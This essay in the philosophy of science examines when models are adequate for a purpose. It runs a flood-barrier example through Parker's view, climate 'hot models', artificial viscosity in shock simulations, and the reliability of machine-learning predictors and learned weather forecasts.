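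Evaluators can also test a model's components. Engineers sometimes set requirements in advance, for example that a component's values for a variable must stay within 5 per cent of observed values. At the barrier, someone could compare the winds the program uses with those measured at the harbour.

A direct test examines a sample of uses of the type in question. The program's last 40 storms are a direct test if they were similar to tonight's and the officers used the program as they will tonight. Parker points out that the strength of such a test depends on the size of the sample and on whether success was unusually easy or hard in it. Suppose that only one of the 40 storms took the water past 110 centimetres. A program that always forecast dry streets would have been right for the other 39. The real program's 38 close forecasts would then be good evidence that it comes within 10 centimetres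 of the peak, but poor evidence that it can distinguish a flood from a near miss.

Direct tests are often impossible or undesirable. Directly testing whether a model correctly simulates how radioactive material would spread from a breached nuclear reactor would require a breach. Climate scientists make projections for several scenarios of future emissions, but at most one scenario will happen, so the projections for the others can't be tested directly. In such cases evaluators use indirect tests, which examine the model in other uses. They might check how well the reactor model simulates the spread of other materials in other places. But if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor, and it is often hard to say how weak.

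Past success may therefore not carry over. A fully accurate model should fit good observations wherever and whenever it is tested. An adequate model need only do well in the type of use for which it is adequate, and a small change can take its users outside that type. Parker describes a weather model that forecasts well until its users estimate the starting conditions from a narrower range of information. At the barrier, 40 successes with the weather service's old wind forecasts are little evidence of how the program will perform with the corrected ones.

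Haasnoot and colleagues could not test their model directly because it covered future decades. They checked that it included the relevant variables, and that its simulations of past years correctly showed whether water in some important lakes was above or below the level at which serious damage begins. They also changed the dikes in the model and asked whether experts and local people found the resulting reductions in flood damage plausible. After answering yes to a series of such questions, they concluded that the model was adequate. Parker observes that they did not explain why these answers together were enough, and she thinks philosophers still need to work out how to combine such evidence. An officer who knows that a program is well built, has one faulty component and has made 38 good forecasts therefore has no formula for combining these facts.

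### Errors that cancel

Combining the evidence is harder still because the same test result can count for or against adequacy, depending on how the model works. If a model is an accurate representation, all its variables should fit the observations. But a program can be adequate for predicting peaks either because all its errors are small, in which case the winds it works from should be close to the measured winds, or because it has large errors that regularly offset each other, in which case those winds may be far off. Parker concludes that an evaluator often cannot say how well such a variable should fit without assuming something about why the model would be adequate.

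Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let A be the hypothesis that the surge program is adequate, A₁ that it is adequate with small errors, and A₂ that it is adequate with large errors that cancel. Let E be the finding that its winds were 3 metres per second too weak. If A₁ and A₂ are the only ways of being adequate, then

P(E given A) = P(E given A₁) × P(A₁ given A) + P(E given A₂) × P(A₂ given A).

Suppose E has a probability of 0.05 given A₁, 0.6 given A₂, and 0.3 if the program is not adequate at all. An officer who thinks that an adequate program would have small errors with probability 0.8 gets P(E given A) = 0.16, which is less than 0.3, so the finding should lower her credence that the program is adequate. Her colleague has the same data and disagrees with her only about how the program works. He puts the same probability at 0.2 and gets P(E given A) = 0.49, so the finding should raise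 his credence.

Modellers therefore cannot always improve a model by improving its parts. Winsberg and Harvard report that climate modellers quite often represent cloud formation inaccurately on purpose, to offset other known errors in their models. A more accurate account of clouds could make such a model worse at projecting the climate of 2100. Parker also suggests, more hopefully, that by comparing several variables with observations, an evaluator may learn what makes a model adequate, and so have a better idea of when it will stop being adequate.

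### Explaining without predicting

A model can get a quantity badly wrong and still be adequate for explaining something about it. Winsberg and Harvard give the example of a simple energy-balance model, whose purpose is to explain why the Earth has an equilibrium temperature instead of heating up indefinitely under the Sun. The model treats the Earth as a uniform sphere that gains and loses energy only through radiation.

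Sunlight delivers *S* = 1,368 watts to each square metre that faces it. A sphere of radius *R* intercepts as much sunlight as a disc of the same radius, which has an area of π*R*². The Earth reflects a fraction of the light, called its albedo and written α, and absorbs the rest:

energy in = (1 − α) × π*R*² × *S*

To work out the outgoing energy, the model treats the Earth as a black body, an ideal object that gives off heat according to the Stefan–Boltzmann law. By this law, each square metre radiates σ*T*⁴ watts, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Since the whole sphere radiates, and its surface is 4π*R*²,

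energy out = 4π*R*² × σ*T*⁴

At equilibrium the two are equal. The π*R*² cancels, which leaves

*T* = ((1 − α)*S* / 4σ)^(1/4)

With an albedo of 0.3, this gives about 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. The Earth's actual average temperature is around 15 °C.

Someone who wanted to know the temperature would reject this model for its error of 33 degrees, but the error does not affect the model's explanation of the equilibrium. At 255 kelvins the imaginary planet absorbs about 239 watts per square metre of its surface and radiates the same amount. If something warmed it to 265 kelvins, it would radiate about 280 watts and still absorb 239, so it would cool. At 245 kelvins it would radiate only about 204 watts and warm up.

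Winsberg and Harvard expect readers to wonder how a model that is so wrong about the Earth's temperature could be adequate for any purpose to do with it. They answer that the model is literally true of an abstract system, a perfectly simple sphere in uniform radiation, and that understanding this system gives people insight into one of the main causes at work on the real Earth. This answer is incomplete, because many abstract systems have nothing to do with the Earth. The model's explanation applies to the real Earth only because the real Earth, like the sphere, sheds more heat as it warms.

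Users can also correct the model's temperature by multiplying σ by the Earth's emissivity, the fraction of a black body's radiation that the Earth gives off, which is now about 0.62. The result is about 287 kelvins, or 14 °C. But the 0.62 comes from measurements of the present Earth, and greenhouse gases change it. The corrected model gives a temperature that people already knew, and cannot by itself predict how much that temperature will rise if they burn more coal.

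### The "hot" climate models

Climate scientists recently had to decide how to use some models that seemed adequate for only part of their work. In the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), research groups ran their latest models on the same scenarios so that people could compare the results. One important result is climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Estimates had stayed within the same range for decades. But about 20 per cent of the new models gave 5 °C or more, according to the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*.

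Parker noted in a talk, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), that these "hot models" had excellent pedigrees, represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and did well on a range of performance tests. Their developers thought they were at least as good as the previous generation. The CMIP6 models treat ice, water and clouds in more detail than earlier models did. But individual improvements can also change how sensitive a model is to some of the processes that cause warming, as Palm (2022) explains in a NASA summary. This could happen, for example, if a better component replaced one whose error had been offsetting an error elsewhere in the model.

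Climate scientists customarily gave each model's results equal weight, a practice known as model democracy. If four models give a climate sensitivity of 3 °C and a fifth gives 5 °C, the plain average is 3.4 °C. Giving the fifth a quarter of the normal weight lowers the average to about 3.1 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, stopped treating the CMIP6 models' temperature projections as equally plausible because it judged the hot models likely to be too hot. In *Too Hot To Be True*, Lange (2022) lists the IPCC's evidence as past climates, observed surface temperatures, the heat content of the oceans and models of physical processes. In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in Nature, Hausfather and colleagues urged other researchers to follow the IPCC's example.

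Parker points out that scientists gave the hot models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. If they had asked only whether the models were good, they would have had to give one answer for every use.

Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that the IPCC's figures created a problem for researchers who study local effects, daily extremes or rainfall. An engineer who designs drains needs simulated rainstorms, which she cannot get from a corrected figure for global warming. Hausfather and colleagues claimed that a world 2 °C warmer looks largely the same however it gets there, apart from some differences that depend on the speed of warming and on particles in the air. If so, a model that reaches 2 °C twenty years too early may still be adequate for simulating the rain at 2 °C, though not for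 estimating when that rain will come. The geographer Mike Hulme disputed the claim in a reply to Nature, *‘Climate alone won’t define future worlds’*, arguing that worlds at 2 °C could differ radically in their politics, economies and technology. He is surely right, but his objection applies to predicting how people will live at 2 °C, which is a different purpose from simulating rain.

### Objections and replies

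Even after this testing, evaluators may not know whether a model is adequate. Joel Katzav argued in 2014 that this is the usual situation with climate models, since nobody can establish that they predict long-term changes to within a stated margin of error. He proposed evaluating them instead by whether their results are real possibilities, meaning, very roughly, things people have no good reason to think impossible. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, so Katzav has offered an easier purpose rather than an alternative to her view. She recommends the same move in general, advising people who cannot tell whether a model is adequate for what they want to look for a less ambitious purpose that would still be useful.

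Parker's reply answers Katzav's objection, but it gives the officer less than she wanted. A flood is a real possibility in almost any storm. If the officer had closed the barrier for all 40 storms in the record, she would have spent 40 million euros to prevent one flood costing 20 million. To do better, she has to know something about how likely a flood is. Parker accepts that people sometimes remain very uncertain whether a model is adequate for any purpose they care about. She calls this an unfortunate fact about what they can know, and says no theory of evaluation will remove the uncertainty.

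Another objection is that, under Parker's definitions, a model can count as inadequate because of other people's failures. If the stand-in misreads a perfect forecast, the program counts as inadequate, though the fault is his. Parker answers that it counts as inadequate only for that purpose in that sort of use, and may be adequate whenever a trained officer is on duty. Scientists often have to work with imperfect methods and want to know whether they will still succeed. The definitions also don't imply that the city should fix the problem by changing the program. It could instead train the stand-in, or print "above average sea level" next to the number.

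Some critics think that the view undervalues accuracy. They expect that once computers are fast enough to run a detailed model as quickly as a crude one, only how a model represents its target will matter. Parker agrees that highly accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but faster computers will not make people think faster, and people may still learn more from a simple model that they can follow. She adds that her view is meant for today's science, in which a model that takes too long to run can be as inadequate for its purpose as one that misrepresents its target. She answers a related objection, that scientists sometimes just want an accurate representation, by saying that this is also a purpose.

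That last reply makes her view hard to refute, since anything a critic values in a model can be counted as another purpose. The better argument for accuracy is that it helps people judge adequacy in new conditions. When a storm is unlike any in the record, the officer can no longer rely on direct tests. The officer's best evidence may be that the program represents the main causes of a surge well enough to predict this one. Parker's view allows for this, because she counts a model's construction as evidence, but it means that accuracy matters most when there are no records of similar conditions.

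In *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) extend the view to data models, which are cleaned or otherwise processed versions of data, such as a global temperature record assembled from many weather stations. They hold that data models, too, should be judged by their adequacy for particular purposes. For example, the amount of water in a rain gauge depends on the wind as well as the rain, so a reading of 35 millimetres can be informative about either.

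Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose stops being a good way to evaluate data when the people who generate them are not the people who use them. Wallis's case comes from bioinformatics, specifically the computer analysis of data about communities of microbes. To take another example, suppose an institute averages tide-gauge readings over six hours and publishes the averages for researchers who study the slow rise of the sea. The averaging lowers every storm peak. The staff cannot check whether the data are adequate for forecasting floods if they do not know that an officer at a flood barrier will use them, and the officer may not know that the institute averaged the readings.

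Parker could reply that the data are inadequate for the officer's purpose whether or not anyone can find out. Bokulich and Parker also stress that a dataset's history, including how people reused and altered it, matters when evaluating it for a new use. If the institute publishes that history, the officer can check the data's adequacy herself, but only if she can understand the history. The institute must also choose how to process its readings before it knows who will want them, and asking "adequate for what?" does little to help it choose. Wallis's challenge therefore seems to be a stronger objection to using adequacy as a working test than to Parker's definitions, though a view of evaluation is much less useful if evaluators cannot apply it.

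### Whether "adequate" only means "accurate"

A sceptic might say that Parker has merely renamed accuracy. On this view, nobody thought the surge program was right about the sea floor. People wanted to know whether its output was accurate, and when they call the program adequate, they mean that it is.

A model can be adequate for some purposes even if its output is inaccurate. The energy-balance model is adequate for explaining the equilibrium although its output is off by 33 degrees. Sindhuja Bhakthavatsalam and Nancy Cartwright go further and argue that, for many scientific purposes, a theory need not be even roughly right about what people observe. Even when the purpose is prediction, a model's adequacy does not depend only on the size of its error. If the program predicts 60 centimetres and the water reaches 90, it is off by 30 centimetres, but the officer correctly leaves the gates open.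 If it predicts 109 and the water reaches 111, it is off by only 2, but the officer wrongly leaves the gates open and the streets flood. A program that always predicts heights 15 centimetres too low is adequate for an officer who knows this and adds 15.

The sceptic can answer that in these last cases the officer's conclusion about whether the water will pass 110 is still accurate. This seems right for predictive purposes. Winsberg and Harvard themselves explain adequacy largely in terms of truth. On their account, an adequate model is often one from which people can infer claims that are likely enough to be true, accurately enough and over a broad enough range of cases. And in Parker's first sense, calling the program adequate tonight for predicting whether the water will pass 110 means little more than that the officer will use it and get the right answer, so she cannot offer its adequacy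 as a reason to trust that answer.

Parker's second sense does give the officer a reason. If people who use the program in this way on storms like tonight's are very likely to be right about the 110 centimetres, then she is probably right tonight, whatever the sea floor is like. But she has to be careful about which storms she counts as evidence. The program may be right about the streets in 39 storms out of 40 because it usually forecasts 60 or 70 centimetres, well below 110. When it forecasts 100, as it does tonight, it may be right much less often.

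## Reliability without truth

The officer's main evidence about the surge program is its record. If that record were long and varied enough, she might conclude that the program is true, or nearly so, and stop worrying about the sea floor. Philosophers have a well-known argument for this inference, but a trick that physicists use to simulate explosions is a counterexample to it.

### From success to truth

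Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Applied to a single model, the argument is:

1. The model has made many successful predictions.
2. If it were not at least approximately true, so much success would be very unlikely.
3. So it is probably at least approximately true.

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender pointed out in 2004 that the argument ignores how common true theories are to begin with. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate models are approximately true, and that 95 per cent of these succeed but only 5 per cent of the 980 false ones do. Then 19 true models and 49 false ones succeed, so a successful model has a 19 in 68 chance of being approximately true, or about 28 per cent.

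The second premise is also doubtful. In 1981, Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. Realists, who defend the argument, can answer that the people who used these theories did not yet know that they were false, and that science has since replaced them. This answer does not fit an example Eric Winsberg gave in 2006, because the people who use it have always known that it is false.

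### Artificial viscosity

An explosion drives air outwards faster than sound can travel, and a shock wave forms. The air's pressure, density and temperature jump as the shock passes. In air, a strong shock is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

A simulation divides the air into cells, perhaps 1 centimetre wide, and stores one pressure, density and velocity for each. To calculate how the air will move next, the program has to estimate how steeply the pressure changes by comparing neighbouring cells. This works where the pressure changes gradually, but the estimate is useless at a shock, where almost the whole jump in pressure falls between two cells.

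The program also leaves out friction, because air has so little that it hardly matters outside shocks. Inside a real shock, though, friction and heat conduction turn some of the energy of motion into heat. In the simulation, that energy remains as motion, and the pressure in the cells behind the shock swings above and below its correct value. These swings can grow until the simulation breaks down.

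John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer published a remedy in 1950. They added an extra pressure to the equations, which physicists call artificial viscosity (viscosity is a fluid's internal friction). In one common form, the extra pressure in a cell that is shrinking is

*q* = *c*² × ρ × (Δ*u*)²

where ρ is the density, Δ*u* is the difference in velocity between the cell's two sides, and *c*² is a number that the modeller chooses, often around 2. In cells that are not shrinking, *q* is zero. Suppose the air has a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and one side of a cell is catching up with the other at 100 metres per second. With *c*² = 2, *q* is 24,000 pascals, about a quarter of normal air pressure. If the difference is only 0.1 metres per second, as it might be in a loud noise, *q* is 0.024 pascals. The term therefore has almost no effect except at a shock.

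At the shock, the extra pressure resists the squeezing and turns motion into heat. This spreads the jump over several cells, so the program can estimate the slope again. The swings die down, and the simulation gets the shock's speed and the pressure behind it nearly right.

No real fluid behaves like this. Friction in real air is proportional to how quickly the velocity changes with distance, but the artificial term grows with the square of that rate and also depends on cell size. Where the velocity changes steadily, halving the cells halves Δ*u* and cuts *q* to a quarter, although the air is the same. With 1-centimetre cells, the simulated shock is a few centimetres thick, tens of thousands of times thicker than in real air.

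Winsberg argues that artificial viscosity is not even approximately true of fluids, although people use it successfully in a wide range of simulations. In his view, a simulation gets its credibility partly from the theory behind it and partly from the past success of the techniques used to build it. People often simulate things because they have few measurements of them, so they cannot simply compare the outputs with the world. An engineer who simulates a new kind of explosion can still point to the many other simulations in which artificial viscosity has worked.

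The officer's surge program may contain a similar trick. Programs that simulate flooding often keep a thin film of water on dry ground, because some of their equations divide by the depth. Programmers don't believe that the carpet shop is always a millimetre under water, but they have used such films in many earlier programs and know that they barely affect the simulated peak at the harbour.

### The realist's reply

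A realist can reply that true physics explains the success of artificial viscosity. Suppose a shock moves through still air at 680 metres per second, twice the speed of sound. Relative to the shock, air enters at that speed with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and leaves at 255 metres per second with a density of 3.2. Both flows equal 816 kilograms per second through each square metre, because the shock neither creates nor destroys air. Momentum and energy balance in the same way. Given the shock's speed and the air ahead of it, these three balances determine the density, pressure and velocity of the air behind it, whatever happens inside the shock. Artificial viscosity moves momentum between cells and turns motion into heat, but it leaves total mass, momentum and energy unchanged, so the balances still hold.

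The realist is right about the physics, and the engineer can use the explanation to see which outputs to trust. She can rely on the speed of the shock and the pressure behind it, but not on its thickness or on any chemical reaction that depends on the temperature inside it. Von Neumann and Richtmyer gave a version of this argument themselves, so the case for their technique never depended only on its track record.

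But in giving this reply, the realist abandons the original argument, which was that we can infer a term is true when simulations containing it succeed. He now starts from a theory he already has reason to believe, and infers that a false term will do no harm in certain outputs. Someone who had seen only the successful simulations could not have worked out which of their parts were true. The explanation also does not cover every output. When a simulated shock bounces off a wall, artificial viscosity overheats the gas next to the wall, an error William Noh analysed in 1987. An engineer who knows the technique's record, including its failures, will distrust the computed temperature there.

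### Friedman's "as if"

Milton Friedman defended false assumptions more generally in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what they want to predict, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He was answering critics who complained that real firms do not make the calculations that economic theory attributes to them. For example, one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he plays as if he worked out the angles with complicated formulas, though nobody thinks he does. Similarly, he argued, firms behave as if they maximised profits, partly because firms that stray too far from this go out of business.

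The philosopher Daniel Hausman made the main objection in *Why Look under the Hood?* (1992). He compared Friedman to someone who says a road test is the only relevant test of a used car, so the buyer has no reason to look at the engine. This would be right if she could test the car on every journey she will make. But she can test it on only a few, and a cracked engine block is evidence about how the car will do on the others.

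If, as Friedman suggested, firms fit the theory because competition ruins those that don't, an economist has no reason to expect it to fit a port authority that has no competitors and has its losses covered by the government. The authority's past charges might fit the theory anyway, but unless the economist asks how it sets them, he will have no warning when they stop fitting. The physicist can explain why artificial viscosity is harmless and where it stops being so. Friedman had a partial explanation of this kind for firms, but his rule gave economists no reason to check it.

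### Learned predictors

Some models have few explicit assumptions to examine. Suppose the city replaces its surge program with a neural network. Programmers choose the network's general form and give it the records of thousands of storms, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers to reduce its errors. Nobody specifies whether the sea floor is smooth or rough, so the officer has no such assumption to believe or reject.

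Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry. A psychiatrist who helps build a traditional model picks out features of a brain scan that mean something to her colleagues, such as the thickness of the cortex. A neural network constructs its own features from the scan, which scientists often cannot match to any concept they have. People still make assumptions when they choose the training data and decide how to measure error, but these are not assumptions about how the system being modelled works.

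Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a reason for trusting such outputs in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. For example, people had good reason to trust their eyes long before anyone understood optics. Their version, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives correct enough results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: tests of the code and its outputs, checks that different models agree, the history of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán later extended the view to machine learning.

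A familiar difficulty for reliabilism is that one output belongs to many classes with different success rates. Suppose the surge program is right about the streets in 98 per cent of all storms, but in only 60 per cent of those for which it forecasts a peak between 95 and 109 centimetres. Tonight's storm belongs to both classes, and the definition of reliability does not specify which figure the officer should use. The second is clearly better for her decision, but only because she knows that near misses are harder to predict than calm nights.

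Nancy Cartwright (2020), in *Why Trust Science?*, sees an advantage in this difficulty, because calling something reliable makes people ask "Reliable for what?" She points out that many products of science, such as measures, devices and data sets, are neither true nor false, so people can only ask whether they will do a particular job. She also thinks that a principle's success in one setting does not automatically support it in another where people measure things differently. If the city moved its tide gauge to the other side of the harbour, it would need a new argument for relying on the program's record.

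Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to learning from these models is a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity. Doctors already have good evidence that a skin lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies photographs of lesions can help them. There is much less evidence linking faces to sexual orientation, so people learn little about either from a network built to detect orientation from photographs, even if it scores well.

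In later work, Sullivan argued that learned models can be useful without resembling their targets. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026), she thinks they are useful when people have a justified way of translating facts about the model into claims about the world. This seems right for artificial viscosity too. Physicists' rule for reading its outputs is to use the pressure behind the shock and ignore the shock's thickness.

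### Predictions and claims about structure

Oh and Jin accept that a good record gives people a reason to believe a model's predictions. They deny that it gives a reason to believe that the model shares the target's structure, meaning its causes, its mechanisms and what would happen if something in it were different. Many scientists train a network, use software to find out which features it relies on, and conclude that these features matter in the world. Oh and Jin argue that this conclusion does not follow, even if the network is perfectly reliable and the software describes it perfectly.

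They support this with three cases. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held back from training, but they relied partly on the markers that show which side of the image is left or right. These markers differed between the positive and negative X-rays, which had come from different sources. When the researchers tested the networks at new hospitals, performance fell by about half.

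In the second case, the misleading feature accompanies the disease wherever anyone can test. For example, sick patients might always lie differently on the table. A network that detects posture and one that detects disease would then give the same answers in every test, so their records would be the same. To tell them apart, someone would have to position a sick patient like a healthy one. In the third case, two networks match the world on every possible input, but only one does so by the same process as the world. Their records are identical, so a scientist who has the right network has it only by luck.

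Artificial viscosity supports this argument. Engineers can read every line of the code and know exactly how the artificial viscosity resists compression. The simulations predict shocks well, but engineers don't conclude from this that friction in real air depends on the size of the simulation's grid cells.

The argument is less convincing for claims about what would happen if something were different. Suppose engineers build a model of the harbour in a tank and set the wind themselves. A network trained on the results gives the right peak at every wind speed they can set, so they can use it to calculate how much higher the water in the tank would rise if the wind were 2 metres per second stronger. By Oh and Jin's own definition, this is a fact about structure. Oh and Jin could reply that the engineers had to know that they set the wind rather than merely observed it, and that this knowledge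 did not come from the network's record. That is true, but it means that a record can support some claims about structure when people know how the data arose, even though it leaves the mechanism open.

The distinction also makes predictions look safer than they are. The posture network predicts well only as long as sick patients lie differently from others. If a hospital starts positioning all its patients the same way, the predictions will fail. A doctor who trusts the network is therefore relying on a belief about structure, namely that nothing the network depends on has changed.

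### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, tried to measure how far a learned model's success carries over. They trained a network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using small images of tissue from one Dutch hospital. They tested it on held-out slides from the same hospital and on 34,904 images from another hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. The change of hospital is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to fit or test a model and those it is now used on.

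They scored the network by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen cancerous image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Over five training runs, the average AUC was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

This is a small drop, but AUC measures only the order of the ratings. Suppose the second hospital's darker stain raised every rating by the same amount. The AUC would not change, but a doctor who kept the first hospital's cut-off would diagnose cancer in more healthy patients. The 0.94 is good evidence that the network detects something the two hospitals share, but weaker evidence that doctors could use it at the second hospital without adjustment.

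Engineers would call all of these outputs predictions. Philosophers of science often use the word more narrowly. A theory accommodates a fact if someone built it to fit that fact, and predicts a fact if it implies the fact without having been built to fit it. Many philosophers think predicted facts support a theory more strongly than accommodated facts do. When astronomers found that the Sun bends starlight as Einstein's theory implied, they were impressed because he had not adjusted the theory to get this result.

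According to Pizzochero and Ratti, a network can correctly classify an image it has never seen without making a prediction in this sense, because training selects the network for the patterns in its images and not for each image separately. A new image from the first hospital contains the same patterns of cancer and staining as the training images, so they count a correct answer as accommodation. An image from the second hospital shares the patterns of cancer but not those of staining, so a correct answer is partly accommodation and partly prediction. If an image shared no patterns with the training images, the network could be right only by luck.

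To place an output between these extremes, they measure how far the new image is from the most similar training images in the network's own encoding. They scale this distance from 0, for an image that coincides with training images, to 1, for one that has nothing in common with them. Using the ten nearest training images, they found a median distance of 0.11 for correct answers at the second hospital, with nine in ten below 0.21. They therefore say that most successful outputs resemble accommodation. They found a similar pattern with ESM-2, a much larger model of proteins, which they tested on 300 proteins added to a database about five years after the model was trained.

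The figure of 0.11 is hard to interpret, however. A network that had learned to ignore staining would place images from both hospitals close together, so it would get low scores because it generalises well. Scores for the two hospitals' images were in fact almost the same. The low scores fit the claim about accommodation, but they do not measure how much of an image is really new.

The median distance was 0.19 for wrong answers, nearly twice that for correct ones. The network's confidence also fell as the distance grew. A hospital could therefore send unfamiliar images to a pathologist. But if it sent only those with a distance above 0.21, it would miss more than half of the errors, which came from fairly familiar images.

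These findings affect trust in a model differently from trust in a single output. As Pizzochero and Ratti say, success on unfamiliar cases is better evidence that the network has found something real, since a network that had learned only the first hospital's staining would have failed at the second. But a doctor with one image in front of her has more reason to trust the answer if the image resembles those the network was trained on.

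### Learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the most important test of these ideas so far, because people have decades of records and check new forecasts every day. A physics-based model starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves equations for how the air will move and heat up. A learned model starts with a similar estimate but uses a neural network trained on past weather to calculate each successive state. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Most learned models still need a physics-based system to estimate the starting state.

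The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts at once, in July. Both run alongside the centre's physics-based models. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) say forecasting centres are beginning to blend learned models into the forecasts they issue.

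Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 did 25 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble on a standard score for ensembles, and WeatherGen did 17 per cent better. A common statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble by 14 per cent.

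Learned models might still fail when the weather breaks a record, because they have learned only from past weather, while the equations for moving air apply at 41 °C as they do at 39. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), using occasions when the weather broke local records for heat, cold and wind set between 1979 and 2017. Three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, compared with ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast. The learned models' errors grew as the margin over the old record grew. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models are structurally limited in forecasting unprecedented weather.

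Two groups disputed this in October 2026, pointing out that Zhang and colleagues had tested models that give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 °C, and the record is 41. A forecast of 40 has a squared error of 4 either way, while a forecast of 42 has a squared error of 0 or 16, which averages 8. Training therefore favours 40, even if the network has correctly learned that the record has a 50% chance of being broken. On the days that reach 42, every forecast will then be 2 degrees too low. This error comes from what the programmers trained the network to forecast and how the researchers picked the days, so it need not show that the network cannot handle new extremes.

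An ensemble can avoid the problem by including some forecasts of 38 and some of 42. Wessel and colleagues found that between 39 and 45 per cent of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, even the physics-based ensemble started 12 hours earlier had no forecast that hot. The statistical correction missed about as few records as the learned ensembles, but partly because it forecast records too often.

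These results depend on what counts as the truth. Not every square of the map has a thermometer, so researchers compare forecasts with reconstructions that combine observations with a physics-based model. Two widely used reconstructions contained about 623,000 and 796,000 cases of record heat in 2022, but only 317,000 cases appeared in both. The learned ensembles clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when Wessel and colleagues used the reconstruction that had helped to train them, but the results were mixed with the other. The researchers therefore also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and the learned ensembles again did better. They still missed about half of the records at the stations, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62 to 63 per cent.

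In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold, and their lead on heat grew with the margin over the old record. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite. However, only 28 cases passed the old heat record by the largest margin in the study, and many of these may belong to the same few heatwaves. On forecasts of such extremes two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 61 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble overall, but 18 per cent worse on the 28 cases when they occurred. Most of its overall lead came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble had forecast these extremes about eight times as often as they occurred.

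Judging a model only on the 28 occasions is unfair, because it rewards any model that always forecasts disaster. Avoiding false alarms is also a skill, and would save the officer's city a million euros a night. But the 61 per cent doesn't show that the model would warn her when the worst happens. The results for wind, which matters most to her, were also weaker. One small learned ensemble did worse than the physics-based one throughout, and two others no longer did better than it on the most extreme winds at longer range.

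The two replies show that Zhang and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion from single forecasts, but they don't show that learned models can forecast any kind of unprecedented weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local record may resemble conditions from elsewhere in the model's training data. A record-breaking day in London might be an ordinary summer day in Seville, in which case a correct forecast would be closer to accommodation than it looks. Both groups also studied only one year of ensemble forecasts.

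### From a test score to a decision

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) set out what people have to assume when they draw conclusions from a test score. They borrow from psychology, where researchers ask whether an intelligence test supports an employer's use of it. In their view, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score rather than to the score itself, and stronger conclusions need more support.

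The most modest conclusion from a model's test results is that it will do equally well on new cases of the same kind. This conclusion is justified if nobody used the test cases to build the model, the cases are an independent random sample from the same source as the new ones, and there are enough of them. The surge program came within 10 centimetres in 38 of 40 storms, an error rate of 5 per cent. Even if those storms were a perfect random sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 0.6 to 17 per cent.

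To conclude that the model will do well on different cases, people need evidence that its performance holds up when the cases change. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for years to compare image classifiers. When another group built a new test set by copying the original method as closely as they could, the classifiers did 11 to 14 per cent worse on it. But their ranking stayed the same, and other studies found that it also held up on quite different photographs. ImageNet scores therefore show fairly well which classifier is better, though they are poor predictors of how often it will be wrong on other photographs.

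The weather studies support a similar distinction. They give a forecaster good reason to prefer a learned ensemble for predicting heat, though the size of its lead depends on which data researchers compare it with. An officer choosing between two surge programs needs only a ranking, but once she has chosen, she needs to know how often the better program misses a flood at her own harbour.

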